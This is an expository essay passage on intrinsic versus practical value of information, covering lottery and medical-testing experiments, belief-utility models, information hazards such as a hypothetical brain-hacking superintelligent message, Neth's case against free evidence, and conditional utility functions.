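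Changing what a person is able to do can help show whether she values information for its own sake. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Making Information More Valuable*, gives the example of a doctor who can put an injured hand in a cast or leave it alone. If a sprain and a break are equally likely, even a small clue is useful to her. Once she can also prescribe gentle exercises, a safe compromise, a small clue no longer changes what she does, so it has no practical value. Someone curious about the bone for its own sake would be just as interested in the clue as before. If a person's curiosity disappears whenever she gets a good compromise or loses the power to act, it was probably practical.

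Whitmeyer also proves that a change makes all information more valuable to an agent, whatever it believes, exactly when the difference between its new and old graphs of expected utility is convex. If we add a terminal value for truth to an agent that already has practical uses for truth, that difference is φ. So the agent will value all information more if φ is convex, and will value some information less if it isn't.

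However, some ways of valuing information for its own sake don't match its practical value in any decision problem. Frankel and Kamenica prove that a measure of how informative a piece of news is matches the news's value in some decision problem if and only if the measure has three properties. It must be zero for news that doesn't change the agent's beliefs, it must never be negative, and its expected total for two pieces of news must not depend on which comes first. Together these properties imply that learning something in stages is worth the same on average as learning it all at once.

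Somebody who simply enjoys changing her mind fails this test. Suppose that she values news by how far it moves her probability. If she starts at 1/2 and hears the truth at once, it moves her by 0.5. If she first gets a hint that moves her to 1/4 or 3/4 and then hears the truth, the hint moves her by 0.25 and the truth by a further 0.375 on average, for a total of 0.625. She never minds learning anything, but she would rather have it in instalments. A practical agent with a decision to make at the end has no reason to care about this. (Theatregoers often do, which may be one reason why a taxi driver's summary is a poor substitute for a play.)

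A preference for avoiding information can't have a practical double. Take the applicant who leaves her letter sealed when her probability of yes is 1/4 and her belief utility is 0.4. Suppose an incurious agent faced a decision in which it could expect 0 when certain of no and 1 when certain of yes. At 1/4 it could expect at most 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, because no single action can do better on either answer than the best action for that answer. No choice of actions and payoffs can raise this to 0.4, so no agent that values cost-free information only as a means would leave the letter sealed.

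Refusing to learn something can be better evidence than seeking it that a person cares about her beliefs for their own sake. A woman who reads everything may be collecting useful facts, perhaps without realising it. But usefulness can't explain why she leaves one envelope unopened if opening it would take no money or effort, nobody else would react, and she trusts herself to respond sensibly to the news. In experiments, people both seek and refuse information, and the same person may do both on the same day.

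## What experiments show about seeking and avoiding information

To find out whether people value information for its own sake, an experimenter has to offer them information they can't use. Usually the experimenter draws a lottery and lets people choose whether to hear the result early, when they can't act on it in the meantime. Most people choose to hear it, but a sizeable minority would rather wait.

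### Useless news about a lottery

Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond (2023), in *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness*, ran an experiment with 700 people at the University of Michigan. Each participant held a raffle ticket. An experimenter rolled a ten-sided die at the front of the room and covered it with a cup before anyone could read it. A participant won $10 if the die and the last digit of her ticket were both odd or both even, which gave her a 50% chance of winning. A computer had the result and could give her a clue. She then answered unrelated questions for about half an hour until somebody lifted the cup.

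Of the participants, 79 chose between learning the result at once and getting a clue that told them nothing, and 70% of them chose to learn the result. The researchers also asked how many cents it would take to make each person switch. Learning the result early was worth an average of 7.6 cents in a lottery worth $5, with the amounts for people who wanted to wait counted as negative. In a second experiment with 250 people, 78% chose to learn the result.

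These findings look reliable. The online appendix to *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness* reports that 65% of the people who faced this choice in 2015 wanted the result, compared with 75% in 2017, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *A Computational Reproduction of "Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness"*, Gauriot, Liu and colleagues reran the analysis on the original data, tried other statistical tests and reached the same conclusions.

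But everyone in the room learned the result when the cup came off, so the choice was between knowing now and knowing in half an hour. Someone who only wanted to know the truth eventually would have had no reason to care. Masatlioglu and colleagues mention a 2010 experiment by Kfir Eliaz and Andrew Schotter that removed the delay, and people's preference for early news was much weaker there. People in these experiments may want early news largely as relief from waiting.

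How an experimenter describes the choice also matters. In *Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information*, Nielsen (2020) offered some people news about a result and others a mathematically equivalent two-stage lottery. People offered the news paid to get it early, while those offered the lottery paid to learn the result later.

The difference could be an exception if it depends on whether the outcome has already happened, as an abstract for Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Social Sciences Seminar* describes it, because someone might well want to know what has happened but not what will happen. However, *Timing and skewness of information revelation*, by Diecidue, Langer and colleagues, tested this explanation and ruled it out. If the wording alone reverses people's choices, those choices are poor evidence of a terminal value.

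People may also enjoy or dislike the process of finding out. In the experiment in *The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains*, most people uncovered an unknown value bit by bit but an unknown probability all at once. Standard theories of early and late news treat the two alike. The paper explains the difference by "process utility", which comes from working through the information rather than from having it.

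### Why people prefer some clues to the whole truth

Masatlioglu and colleagues also offered clues that were more reliable about one result than the other. With a good-news clue, half the winners learned for certain that they had won, while a bad signal lowered everyone else's chance of having won from 1/2 to 1/3. With a bad-news clue, half the losers learned for certain that they had lost, and everyone else's chance of having won rose to 2/3. The clues were equally informative by the researchers' measure, but 79% of the people who had to choose between them preferred the good-news clue.

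People choosing between the good-news clue and no clue valued the clue at 24.2 cents on average, about three times the value that people offered the full result placed on it. Only 13% refused the clue, compared with 30% for the full result. This is hard to explain if people value information in proportion to how much they learn, because the full result contains everything in the clue and more.

Belief utility can explain it. The applicant with the sealed letter had belief utilities of 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 when her probability of good news was 0, 1/4, 3/4 and 1. Suppose her utility rises in a straight line between 1/4 and 3/4. At even odds, she gets 0.5 whether she learns everything or nothing. The two clues give her

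$$\text{Good-news clue:}\quad 0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.433 \approx 0.575$$

$$\text{Bad-news clue:}\quad 0.25 \times 0 + 0.75 \times 0.567 \approx 0.425$$

Someone who likes certainty when the news is good, but likes to keep some hope when it is bad, wants the good-news clue and refuses the bad-news one.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they asked 626 people aged 40 or over about genetic tests for the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Of these people, 28% would refuse a test that revealed their combination of gene variants. Among those who would refuse, 19% would take a test for only a protective variant, but only 4% would take one for only a risky variant. Usefulness can't easily explain this, since the fuller test is at least as useful as either of the others and a warning probably helps more than reassurance. In another study, 600 people took a short intelligence test, and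 17.8% preferred no feedback to the most informative feedback. Of that group, 71% would rather learn only whether they had clearly beaten their own expectations than get the most informative feedback.

The Alzheimer's study didn't offer anyone a real test, and people tend to be more willing to take a hypothetical test than a real one. In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey cite research in which only 25% of the people contacted who had a family history of Alzheimer's were interested in genetic testing.

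### People who choose not to know

People may refuse a medical test only because they dislike needles or don't have time. In *Fantasy and Dread*, Ganguly and Tasoff (2016) removed those reasons when they offered 194 people tests for two types of herpes virus. They split the participants into two groups of 97 to test the effect of mood as well. According to WGBH's *Why we think ignorance is bliss even when it hurts our health* (2014), everyone had to have blood drawn, and anyone who refused a test paid $10 and poured the blood down the sink, so refusing saved no time, pain or money. About 5% refused the test for type 1, and three times as many refused the test for type 2, which people fear more.

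The information was useful, because someone who knows she has herpes can protect her partners. Refusing it is therefore more striking than refusing information about a lottery, but also harder to interpret. Someone may refuse because she would feel obliged to tell her partners and dreads the conversation. In that case she objects to what the knowledge would lead to, not necessarily to having it.

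The lottery experiment in *Fantasy and Dread* avoids this difficulty because participants had no practical use for the news. People were more likely to pay to hear the result early when the prize was larger. Together with the herpes tests, this result suggests that people seek news about things they look forward to and avoid news about things they fear. In a third experiment, about a fictional disease, some people behaved as ordinary expected-utility theory predicts, while others put off testing for longer when the disease was more severe.

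Oster and colleagues followed 1,001 people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disease that usually begins in middle age. A child of someone with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene, and a blood test shows with certainty who has it. None of the participants had taken the test when they joined. Over ten years about 7% did, and only about 5% did so before they had symptoms. The test cost $200–300 in laboratory charges, and perhaps double that with the required consultations. CNN (2016) reported that the participants' answers did not suggest that expense or inconvenience deterred them.

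The test result would have been useful to the people who went untested. People who knew they had the gene were more than twice as likely to retire in a given period as people who knew they didn't, and untested people mostly lived as if they didn't have it. Untested people were also too optimistic. Those in whom an examiner saw unmistakable signs of the disease put their chance of having the gene at 52% on average, and 11% of them said there was no chance they had it.

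Some of this optimism may be a symptom of Huntington disease rather than wishful thinking. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, point out that damage to particular brain regions can leave patients unable to recognise their own decline. This is a serious objection to the evidence from people with clear symptoms, but it doesn't explain why so few people took the test while they were well. Oster and colleagues also found that even people with mild signs hardly changed their estimates.

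In *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein review evidence that investors look at their portfolios less when the stock market is down, which researchers call the "ostrich effect". Checking is just as easy on a bad day, so these investors seem to want to know their balance except when it is likely to be disappointing. Gerd Gigerenzer and Rocio Garcia-Retamero asked people whether they would want to know about future events, such as when their partner would die, and most said they wouldn't want to know about the bad ones.

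Recent work fits this picture but doesn't test it very directly. Scientific Frontline's *New research reveals how dread shapes decision-making* (2026) reports that researchers at Bath and Waterloo analyzed British household surveys and found that dreading a loss affects people's feelings more than six times as strongly as looking forward to an equal gain. Someone who dreads a result may want to get it over with, or may avoid the test that would start the wait. In *Risk taking on behalf of others*, Cappelen, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) found that people choosing for someone else were no more or less likely to pick a lottery when its result would come late. So they either didn't expect the other person to mind waiting or didn't take it into account.

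### Three explanations

The psychologist Tali Sharot and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein propose that people add up three kinds of value when they decide whether to know something. As Lee-Kan, Filipowicz and colleagues (2024), in *DriveStats*, summarise it, instrumental utility comes from using the information, hedonic utility from how it will make the person feel, and cognitive utility from how well it serves her understanding of things she often thinks about. Each person gives the three kinds different weights:

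$$V = w_I I + w_H H + w_C C$$

She seeks the information if the total is positive and avoids it if the total is negative. Suppose all the weights are 1 and a test result has an instrumental utility of 1, a cognitive utility of 3 and a hedonic utility of −5. The total is −1, so she avoids the result. On the natural reading, the result still has a cognitive utility of 3, but her distress outweighs it.

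However, we can't conclude that the value of information is outweighed just because the formula is a sum, since cognitive utility might depend on the circumstances. If it fell to 0 whenever the news was bad, the total would be −4, and she would still refuse.

Lee-Kan and colleagues gave 27 drivers an app that showed fuel costs and carbon emissions, and questioned them before and after ten days of use. The drivers' wish not to know how much they could cut their emissions rose by 0.94 on a scale from −3 to 3, but their other ratings of this information hardly changed. If the wish to know is the weighted sum of the three utilities, either the weights changed or the questions failed to measure something relevant. The result may count against the weighted sum, but only weakly, because the study was small and had no comparison group.

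Belief-utility models don't need to give the truth any value of its own. In Oster and colleagues' model, a person who hasn't taken the test can believe whatever is most comforting, but she has to act on that belief. Let *p* be her chance of having the gene and Ω her loss if she lives as though she were healthy and turns out to be ill. Let δ be the weight she gives to looking forward to good health, and *C* the cost of the test. As long as *p* isn't so high that she stops pretending to be healthy, the value of the test is

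$$p(\Omega - \delta) - C$$

The test saves her from living as if she were healthy when she isn't, but it takes away her comforting belief. If *p* is 0.5, Ω is 0.6 and δ is 0.8, the test is worth −0.1 to her even if it is free. If δ is 0.5 instead, the test is worth 0.05, and a small fee or a long drive could deter her. If δ stays at 0.5 and *p* rises to 0.8, the test is worth 0.08. This explains why people in the study were more likely to take the test as their symptoms got worse, even though nobody could cure them.

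Suppose the person in this model also values knowing the truth for its own sake by some fixed amount. This has the same effect on her choice as making the test cheaper by that amount, so we can't tell from testing rates alone whether she has this terminal value.

In Chen's model of patients who avoid tests, a doctor's grim description of the untreated disease frightens some patients into taking the test and frightens others away from it. The doctor should therefore warn the first kind of patient in advance and comfort the second.

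Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, offers a different explanation. He proposes that agents choose goals partly by their *expected prediction error*, meaning how much better than expected they can expect things to go:

$$U = V - \hat{V}$$

Here *V* is the reward the agent will actually get on average, and *V̂* is its estimate of that reward. If an applicant's prospects are worth 0.5 and she thinks they are worth 0.7, learning the truth will on average disappoint her by 0.2, so she avoids it. If she thinks they are worth 0.3, learning the truth will on average please her, so she seeks it. A coherent agent would already have corrected an estimate that it expected to be wrong, so Gershman assumes that the estimate changes slowly or not at all while the agent is choosing its goal.

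He supports the theory with evidence that people avoid feedback about their looks or intelligence after a hint that it may be bad. He also cites a 1974 experiment in which pigeons chose between an option that always gave food and one that gave it half the time. They preferred the less reliable option when coloured lights signalled in advance whether food was coming, and the reliable one when the lights gave no information. He argues that the delay before the food made the pigeons underestimate its value, so the light was good news on average.

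The human experiments fit less well. Masatlioglu and colleagues told their participants the exact odds before and after every possible clue. If the participants believed them, their expected prediction error was zero for every clue, and they should have been indifferent. Yet fewer than 5% of the people in the second experiment were, and most of the participants preferred good-news clues. The Huntington's data raise another problem. Untested people with few symptoms underestimated their risk by about 10 percentage points, and those with unmistakable signs by nearly 50. By Gershman's theory, the second group should have been the most reluctant to take the test, but people with such signs were the most likely to take it. (The ones who took it may have been less optimistic than the ones who didn't.)

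### Whether the truth was outweighed or cancelled

In nearly all these experiments, people can't learn the truth without also suffering the harm. Someone who learns that she has lost the lottery loses half an hour of hope, and someone who tests positive for herpes has to live with the news. The outweighing, cancelling and reversing agents would all refuse the information in such cases, so to tell them apart we need cases in which the harm happens whether or not they learn the truth.

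The people who developed symptoms of Huntington's disease come closest. They already had much of the bad news, so the test could take away less hope. Of those in the study who acknowledged their symptoms, 30% had taken the test. In another group of patients, 75% of those who noticed symptoms before being tested went on to take it. If the loss of hope had cancelled the value of knowing, we would expect these people to be indifferent. It seems more likely that many of them had wanted to know all along, but had wanted to keep their hope more. But they may also have taken the test for practical reasons, such as getting medicine for the movement symptoms.

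A cleaner experiment would use a riddle. In the first round, participants try to solve one so hard that nearly everybody gets it wrong. A correct answer wins $10, but the computer doesn't announce the winners for half an hour. Participants can find out sooner by reading the solution now, and those who decline never see it. Only those who decline go on to the second round, because they may have an exception to valuing information for its own sake.

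In the second round, they try several new riddles. A coin toss decides whether each riddle carries a $10 prize. After each wrong answer, the computer immediately tells the participant that she was wrong, and she says how much she would pay to read the solution, or how much somebody would have to pay her. When there was a prize, she has lost it whatever she chooses. The solution is useless to her in either case. Suppose she would pay 30 cents for it when there was no prize. The three agents would then differ as follows:

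| How the disappointment affects the truth's value | Price with no prize | Price after losing the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Outweighs it | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| Cancels it | 30 cents | 0 cents |
| Reverses it | 30 cents | −20 cents, for example |

The experimenter should compare responses within each participant, because an average can mislead. If, after losing, half the participants would pay 30 cents to read the solution and the other half would need to be paid 30 cents to read it, the average is zero even though the solution's value has not fallen to zero for anyone.

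Reading the solution might also make a loser feel worse, particularly if the answer is obvious, which could lower the price she would pay even if she still valued the truth as much. To check for this, the experimenter could show the solution to a randomly chosen group of losers and ask all the losers about their mood. Disappointment might make people less curious about everything, so the experimenter should also offer an unrelated fact. If a loser will still pay her usual price for the fact but nothing for the solution, and reading solutions doesn't make losers any sadder, that would be good evidence that losing the prize cancels the value of that particular truth for her.

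## Truths that damage the mind that learns them

We have to reason about the exception that started the argument, because no experimenter could offer people a truth that would wreck their minds. A commenter in CannibalSmith's thread asked whether it would be good to know what a hostile superintelligence would say to hack your brain. Even if everything it said were a lie, it would still be true that it would choose those words, and learning that truth is what would damage you.

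### What kind of harm this is

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom catalogued the ways true information can do harm. One of his examples resembles the hostile message. Bob does whatever a certain scripture says, and he hasn't noticed that it tells him to drink sea water. Somebody who points this out harms him by telling him something true.

Many of Bostrom's hazards need other people, such as an enemy who learns how to build a weapon. In the following cases, the harm can happen in the learner's own mind:

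| Hazard | Example | Source of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychological | Flickering lights trigger an epileptic seizure | An effect of the information |
| Biasing | A number on a wheel of fortune distorts a guess about how many countries Africa has | An effect |
| Temptation | A recovering alcoholic reads a vivid account of a fine wine | An effect |
| Disappointment | A dying mother hears that her son has died in a war | An effect |
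| Mindset | Too much history saps a reader's zest for life | An effect |
| Spoiler | A football fan hears the result before he watches the match | The loss of ignorance |
| Belief-constituted value | Knowledge ends an innocence that someone valued for its own sake | The loss of ignorance |

The last column isn't Bostrom's. He treats spoilers as a kind of disappointment, which is a psychological reaction. He reserves "belief-constituted value" for cases where a person's well-being partly consists in what she knows or attends to, and he admits it's hard to tell these cases from psychological reactions in practice. But a spoiler differs from other bad news because nobody can be in suspense about a result he already knows, whereas the mother could in principle hear about her son without despair.

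We can often tell the two sources of harm apart by asking whether a dry summary would be safe. Bostrom notes that a vivid description can trigger mental processes that a plain account of the same event does not. A friend can safely tell a person with epilepsy that a cartoon contains an explosion with strobe lighting, whereas no summary of the result is safe for the fan.

The hostile message seems to be a neuropsychological hazard, which Bostrom defines as a bad effect that arises from the particular way our brains are built. His real-life example is a 1997 Japanese cartoon with a strobe-lit scene that sent 685 children to hospital by ambulance, though nobody reported lasting damage. The flashes hurt the children, not anything they learned, so this isn't an example of a mind-damaging truth. The commenter who proposed the exception was right to add "if such truths exist".

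If the harm is an effect of knowing a truth, we can count it separately, so the truth may keep its value and be outweighed. In Bostrom's example of a dying mother, some theories of well-being imply that it is good for her to know the facts that matter most to her life, even though knowing them makes her last days miserable. Someone who prefers not to know about her parents' bedroom has no separate harm to weigh. She minds the knowing itself, so the information has negative value for her.

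### Choosing before knowing

"Except truths that damage my mind" sorts truths by what they do to the person who learns them. She can't check what a truth does to her until she has learned it, when it is too late, so she can't accept the harmless answers and decline the harmful one. The exception therefore has to apply to questions, such as what the machine would say, or to sources, such as anything the machine sends.

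In Neth's model of learning, an agent accepts or declines a whole set of possible findings, exactly one of which is true. He suggests thinking of the set as a question.

Pointless truths raise the same difficulty. Kvanvig doubted that anyone could identify them without knowing them, and Wrenn replied that we can know that a question has only pointless answers. His reply works because all the answers to such a question are equally pointless, but the answers to a dangerous question are rarely equally dangerous. For example, "What is written in this letter from the machine?" may have a million harmless possible answers and one that would destroy the reader. She can know that the question is risky, but she can't use Wrenn's method to rule out the one bad answer and keep the rest.

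The agent has to decide using the probability of damage even for the 2010 question, which asks specifically for words that would hack your brain. If such words exist, the true answer is dangerous, but perhaps nothing the machine could say would work, in which case it would be a harmless failed attempt.

That probability depends heavily on the source. If one sentence in a billion could damage a mind, a sentence picked at random is safe enough for almost anyone, but a hostile superintelligence wouldn't pick at random. It might also wait until the agent has agreed to listen before composing its message. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the usual guarantee that free evidence can't hurt fails in strategic settings, where the state of the world isn't independent of what the agent does. So the agent should use the probability of damage *given that it listens to this sender*,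 which may be far higher than the share of sentences that are dangerous.

### When the exception changes the decision

Let *q* be that chance. Suppose, as before, that the truth is worth 3, that damage lowers utility by 10 and that refusing to listen leaves the agent at 0. Suppose also that the agent learns the truth whether or not the message damages it. The expected utility of listening is then

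$$\text{Outweighed:}\quad 3(1-q) - 7q = 3 - 10q$$

$$\text{Cancelled:}\quad 3(1-q) - 10q = 3 - 13q$$

$$\text{Reversed:}\quad 3(1-q) - 12q = 3 - 15q$$

The outweighing agent listens if the risk *q* is below 0.30, the cancelling agent if it is below 3/13 (about 0.23), and the reversing agent if it is below 0.20. All three listen at a 10% risk and refuse at 50%. At 25%, listening is worth 0.5 to the outweighing agent and −0.25 to the cancelling agent, so the outweighing agent listens and the cancelling agent refuses. Cancelling the truth's value rather than outweighing it changes the decision only when the risk is between about 23% and 30%.

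If a truth is worth *v* and the possible harm is *h*, an agent stops listening when the risk of harm reaches *v*/*h* if harm outweighs the truth's value, or *v*/(*v* + *h*) if harm cancels it. These thresholds converge quickly as the harm grows. For a truth worth 3 and damage that lowers utility by 1,000, they are 0.3% and about 0.2991%. Nobody can estimate the chance of a brain-hacking message precisely enough for that difference to matter. For anyone who dreads losing her mind and puts a modest value on the truth, the 2010 reply was right in practice, even if she does have an exception.

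The gap is wide only when the truth is worth a lot compared with the harm. If the truth is worth 12 and the harm is still 10, the outweighing agent listens at any level of risk, while the cancelling agent listens only when the risk is below 12/22, or about 55%.

A refusal at 25% also doesn't show that an agent has an exception. The calculation assumed that the damaged agent still knows the truth, but a mind that the machine has broken may not understand anything. In that case, listening brings either the truth without damage or damage without the truth. The outweighing agent's expected utility is then 3(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, and it too stops listening at 3/13, or about 23%. It has no exception, and refuses at 25% because the damage would also deprive it of the truth.

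### Letting someone else read it first

Suppose the agent has a trusted reader who reads the message first, always recognises a damaging one and passes on only the harmless ones. The agent then gets 3 if the message is harmless and 0 if the reader withholds it, which makes its expected utility 3(1 − *q*), whichever kind of agent it is. The reader's worth is the difference between this and what the agent would have got alone:

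| Chance of damage | Expected utility with the reader | Reader's worth if value is outweighed | Reader's worth if value is cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 2.25 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

At low risks, both agents would listen even without the reader, so the reader saves both from damage. It is worth more to the cancelling agent, because the outweighing agent also loses a truth it would have valued. At high risks, both agents would refuse to listen without the reader, so the reader only adds the harmless truths they would have missed. The reader is worth most to each agent at the level of risk where that agent would otherwise be undecided about listening.

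With the reader's help, both agents hear the same messages as long as the truth is worth less than the harm. If the truth were worth 12, they would hear different ones. The outweighing agent would want every message passed on, since a damaging truth would still be worth a net 2 to it, and it would no longer need a reader. The cancelling agent would still want the reader to withhold the damaging messages.

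If the reader withholds a message, the agent learns that it was dangerous. The applicant in the earlier example couldn't ask a friend to tell her only good news, because she would have inferred the bad news from his silence. Silence is much less of a problem here, because you can know that a message would damage you without knowing its contents, though knowing this may make you want to look.

Real readers make mistakes, so suppose this one recognises every harmless message but misses one damaging message in ten. If the original risk was 50%, a message she passes on has a 1 in 11 chance of being damaging, and both agents should listen. If the original risk was 90%, the chance is still about 47%, so neither agent should listen even to messages she approves, and she is no use to them. The outweighing agent listens to approved messages if the original risk was below 81%, and the cancelling agent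 if it was below 75%. The exception again matters only between the two thresholds, which are now much higher.

The harder problem is that the message may harm the reader who screens it. If it breaks any human mind, screening only moves the damage to her, and her opinion afterwards is useless. A reader whose mind works differently might be safe, as a viewer without photosensitive epilepsy is safe from the cartoon, but then her safety is no evidence that the message is safe for the agent. She has to know what would damage the agent's mind without relying on how the message affects her own. If the danger lies in the wording, she can paraphrase the message instead of withholding it, and the agent then gets the full 3 every time.

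### Refusing because of what you would do next

These agents avoid damage because they care about their minds. Neth's argument suggests that an agent might refuse the message even if it didn't care about its mind.

I. J. Good's theorem, that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off on average, assumes that the agent is certain that it will *conditionalize*. An agent conditionalizes if, when it learns a fact, it gives every claim the probability it previously gave that claim on the supposition of that fact. Neth argues that a rational agent shouldn't be certain that it will do this. It might have a stroke, for instance, and people who have read about common fallacies have reason to think they might commit them. He adds that AI agents can malfunction too, and in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) he argues that such agents might not value learning.

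In Neth's main example, a fair coin will be tossed twice, and Ann may bet on the second toss. A safe bet always pays $0. A risky bet on either side wins $1 or loses $2, so it is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, and Ann takes the safe bet. She can see the first toss for free before choosing. But she thinks there is some probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy and, after seeing heads, become 90% sure that tails is next. The risky bet on tails would then seem to be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, and she would take it. By her current beliefs, it would still be worth −0.5. Looking at the first toss therefore has an expected value of −ε/2, compared with 0 for not looking, so she should refuse to look.

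One might complain that the first toss is useless to Ann anyway. Neth therefore gives her a coin with an unknown bias, so that after one head she ought to give the next head a probability of 2/3. If she reasons well, she will make a small bet that wins or loses $1, which is worth 1/3. If she is overconfident, she may make a reckless bet that wins $2 or loses $10, which is really worth −2. (Neth makes her 90% confident, but at exactly 90% the two bets tie, so she has to be slightly more confident than that.) The expected value of looking is

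$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1-\varepsilon) - 2\varepsilon$$

This is negative if ε is more than 1/7. The evidence is free, true and relevant, and she should still turn it down.

Ann need never make the mistake, as long as she can't be sure in advance that she'll reason perfectly. Neth thinks this explains why we can be right to avoid a manipulative person even if everything he says is true. We suspect we won't give his words the weight we now think they deserve.

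A hostile superintelligence would be a far better manipulator than that, and probably more dangerous than Ann's coin. Neth's general results assume that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to which action is best. When Ann commits the fallacy, her bet still wins half the time. A machine that knew how the second toss would land could try to mislead her only towards the losing side. Each mistake would then cost her $2 instead of 50 cents on average, and her expected loss would be 2ε.

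### How much of the exception this explains

Suppose an agent values the truth at 3 in every circumstance and has no terminal dislike of damage to its mind. If the message damages its mind, it will make foolish choices, such as giving away its savings, that lower its utility by 10 on average. If the probability of damage is *q*, listening is worth 3 − 10*q*, so the agent refuses when *q* is above 0.30. It makes the same choice as the outweighing agent, but the loss of 10 is entirely instrumental. This strengthens the 2010 reply, because the values that weigh against the dangerous truth needn't include a terminal dislike of mind damage. Almost any other value will suffer if a damaged mind is pursuing it.

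Neth's argument applies only if the agent still has a decision to make. If Ann made the safe bet before watching the coin, the fallacy couldn't lead her to a worse one. In his formula, the value of information is zero if the agent has only one option, because it will do the same thing whatever it comes to believe. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) contains a related result for cautious agents that use a range of probabilities and judge each plan by its worst expected result over that range. Free information can hurt such an agent if it has to act on what it learns, but not if it can fall back on a plan that ignores the information. A brain-hacking message is dangerous partly because it might take away the agent's ability to ignore it.

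We can use this to test whether Neth's argument fully explains someone's refusal. Suppose a woman can hand all her affairs to a trustee before the machine speaks, so that nothing she does afterwards will matter to anyone. If she refused only because she feared making bad decisions, she should now be willing to listen. Most people would still refuse, because they want to keep their minds for reasons other than managing their affairs.

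The argument also doesn't give her an exception that always applies. Neth proves, under certain assumptions, that for every agent who is unsure of conditionalizing, free information is harmful with *some* set of options. With other options, the same agent may have good reason to look. Ann, for example, should look at the biased coin if her chance of overconfidence is only 1/10. But someone who says that mind-damaging truths have no value to her at all means that they have none whatever bets are on offer.

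Neth sets aside two other kinds of case. He assumes that learning doesn't alter the agent's utility function, though changing what the agent wants is probably the first thing a hostile machine would try. His reasoning extends fairly naturally to such changes. If listening might make the agent want to serve the machine, the agent can judge that future by its present values and refuse to listen. He also leaves out information that is unpleasant to have, which excludes the dying mother's grief and any innocence that someone values for its own sake. Even complete confidence in her own reasoning would not give the mother a reason to fear the letter less.

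Suppose, finally, that the trustee is handling the woman's affairs and that, as in the earlier test, an illness is about to damage her mind anyway. If the message would neither upset her nor worsen the damage, and she still doesn't want to hear it, neither fear of damage nor distrust of her own reasoning can explain her exception.

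## When the agent can influence whether the condition holds

In that last test, the illness was going to damage the woman's mind whatever she did. But people can often influence whether the conditions on their values hold, and an exception may then give them a motive to do so. Someone who says "I value this truth only if my mind is sound" has told us how she ranks outcomes in which her mind is sound and how she ranks outcomes in which it is damaged, but not how she compares outcomes of one kind with outcomes of the other.

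With *I* and *D* standing for truth and damage as before, these three agents have the same exception:

$$U = 3I(1-D) - 10D \qquad U = 3I(1-D) \qquad U = 3I(1-D) + 5D$$

All three agents want the truth while their minds are sound and are indifferent to it otherwise. The first would make sacrifices to prevent damage even with no truth at stake, the second would do so only to protect a truth, and the third would seek damage out. They differ only in the constant they add to the value of every outcome with damage. A *conditional utility function*, which has one rule for outcomes where a condition holds and another for outcomes where it doesn't, always includes such a constant, even if it is zero.

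### Paying for consent

Suppose an agent values learning a person's private facts at 3 if she consents and at 0 otherwise. She will consent with probability 0.2, and if she consents, she tells the agent everything. The agent can also put pressure on her, which costs it 1 in time and effort and raises the probability of consent to 0.9. Its expected utility is then

$$\text{No pressure:}\quad 0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$$

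$$\text{Pressure:}\quad 0.9 \times 3 - 1 = 1.7$$

Applying pressure adds 2.1 units of value and subtracts 1, so the agent does it. Most people who attach this condition to their curiosity do so out of respect for the other person, and they would be appalled by the pressure. Yet the agent follows the value as stated, because it never values a fact that it learns without consent.

We can remove the agent's motive to pressure the woman by subtracting 3 from every outcome with consent. Consent followed by learning is now worth 0, the same as no consent, so the agent gains nothing by pressuring her and still loses 1. The agent's choices within each case stay the same. Once the woman has consented, learning the facts is worth 0 and not learning them is worth −3, so learning is still better by 3.

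Adding a constant to all of an agent's utilities never affects its choices, but adding one to only some of them can. Let *p* be the probability of consent, *w*₁ the average utility of outcomes with consent, *w*₀ the average without it and *k* the constant we subtract. The expected utility is

$$p\,(w_1 - k) + (1-p)\,w_0$$

This rises with *p* if *w*₁ − *k* is greater than *w*₀ and falls if it is smaller. The agent is indifferent to consent only if *k* equals *w*₁ − *w*₀.

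Now suppose the woman speaks so fast that the agent learns the facts only half the time. Consent is then worth 1.5 on average. If we still subtract 3, consent is worth −1.5, and the agent would accept a loss of up to 1.05 to lower the probability of consent from 0.9 to 0.2, perhaps by being rude. We should now subtract 1.5, the *expected* value of consent, rather than the value of the facts.

The scale of the utilities in each case also matters. If we multiplied all the utilities in the consent case by 100, the agent would make the same choices within that case, but it would accept much worse outcomes in the other case to do better in the consent case.

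### Desires that lapse

Philosophers have found a similar gap in the ordinary idea of desire. *Desires* (2008), by Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley, argues that a desire relates a person to two propositions, its object and the condition on which it applies. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a blog post about the article, gives the example of wanting an ice cream later if you still feel like it. If you stop feeling like it and have no ice cream, your desire hasn't exactly been frustrated, and it hasn't been satisfied either. McDaniel and Bradley say it is cancelled. (They mean that the desire lapses, whereas in the earlier sections it was the value of information that the exception condition cancelled.)

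This describes the consent case well. The agent's desire is satisfied if the woman consents and it learns the facts, frustrated if she consents and it doesn't, and cancelled if she refuses. But a utility function has to give the refusal a number, and different numbers correspond to different desires:

| What the agent wants | Consent, facts learned | Consent, facts not learned | No consent |
|---|---|---|---|
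| She consents *and* I learn the facts | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| *If* she consents, I learn the facts | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| To be indifferent to consent, when it leads to learning half the time | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

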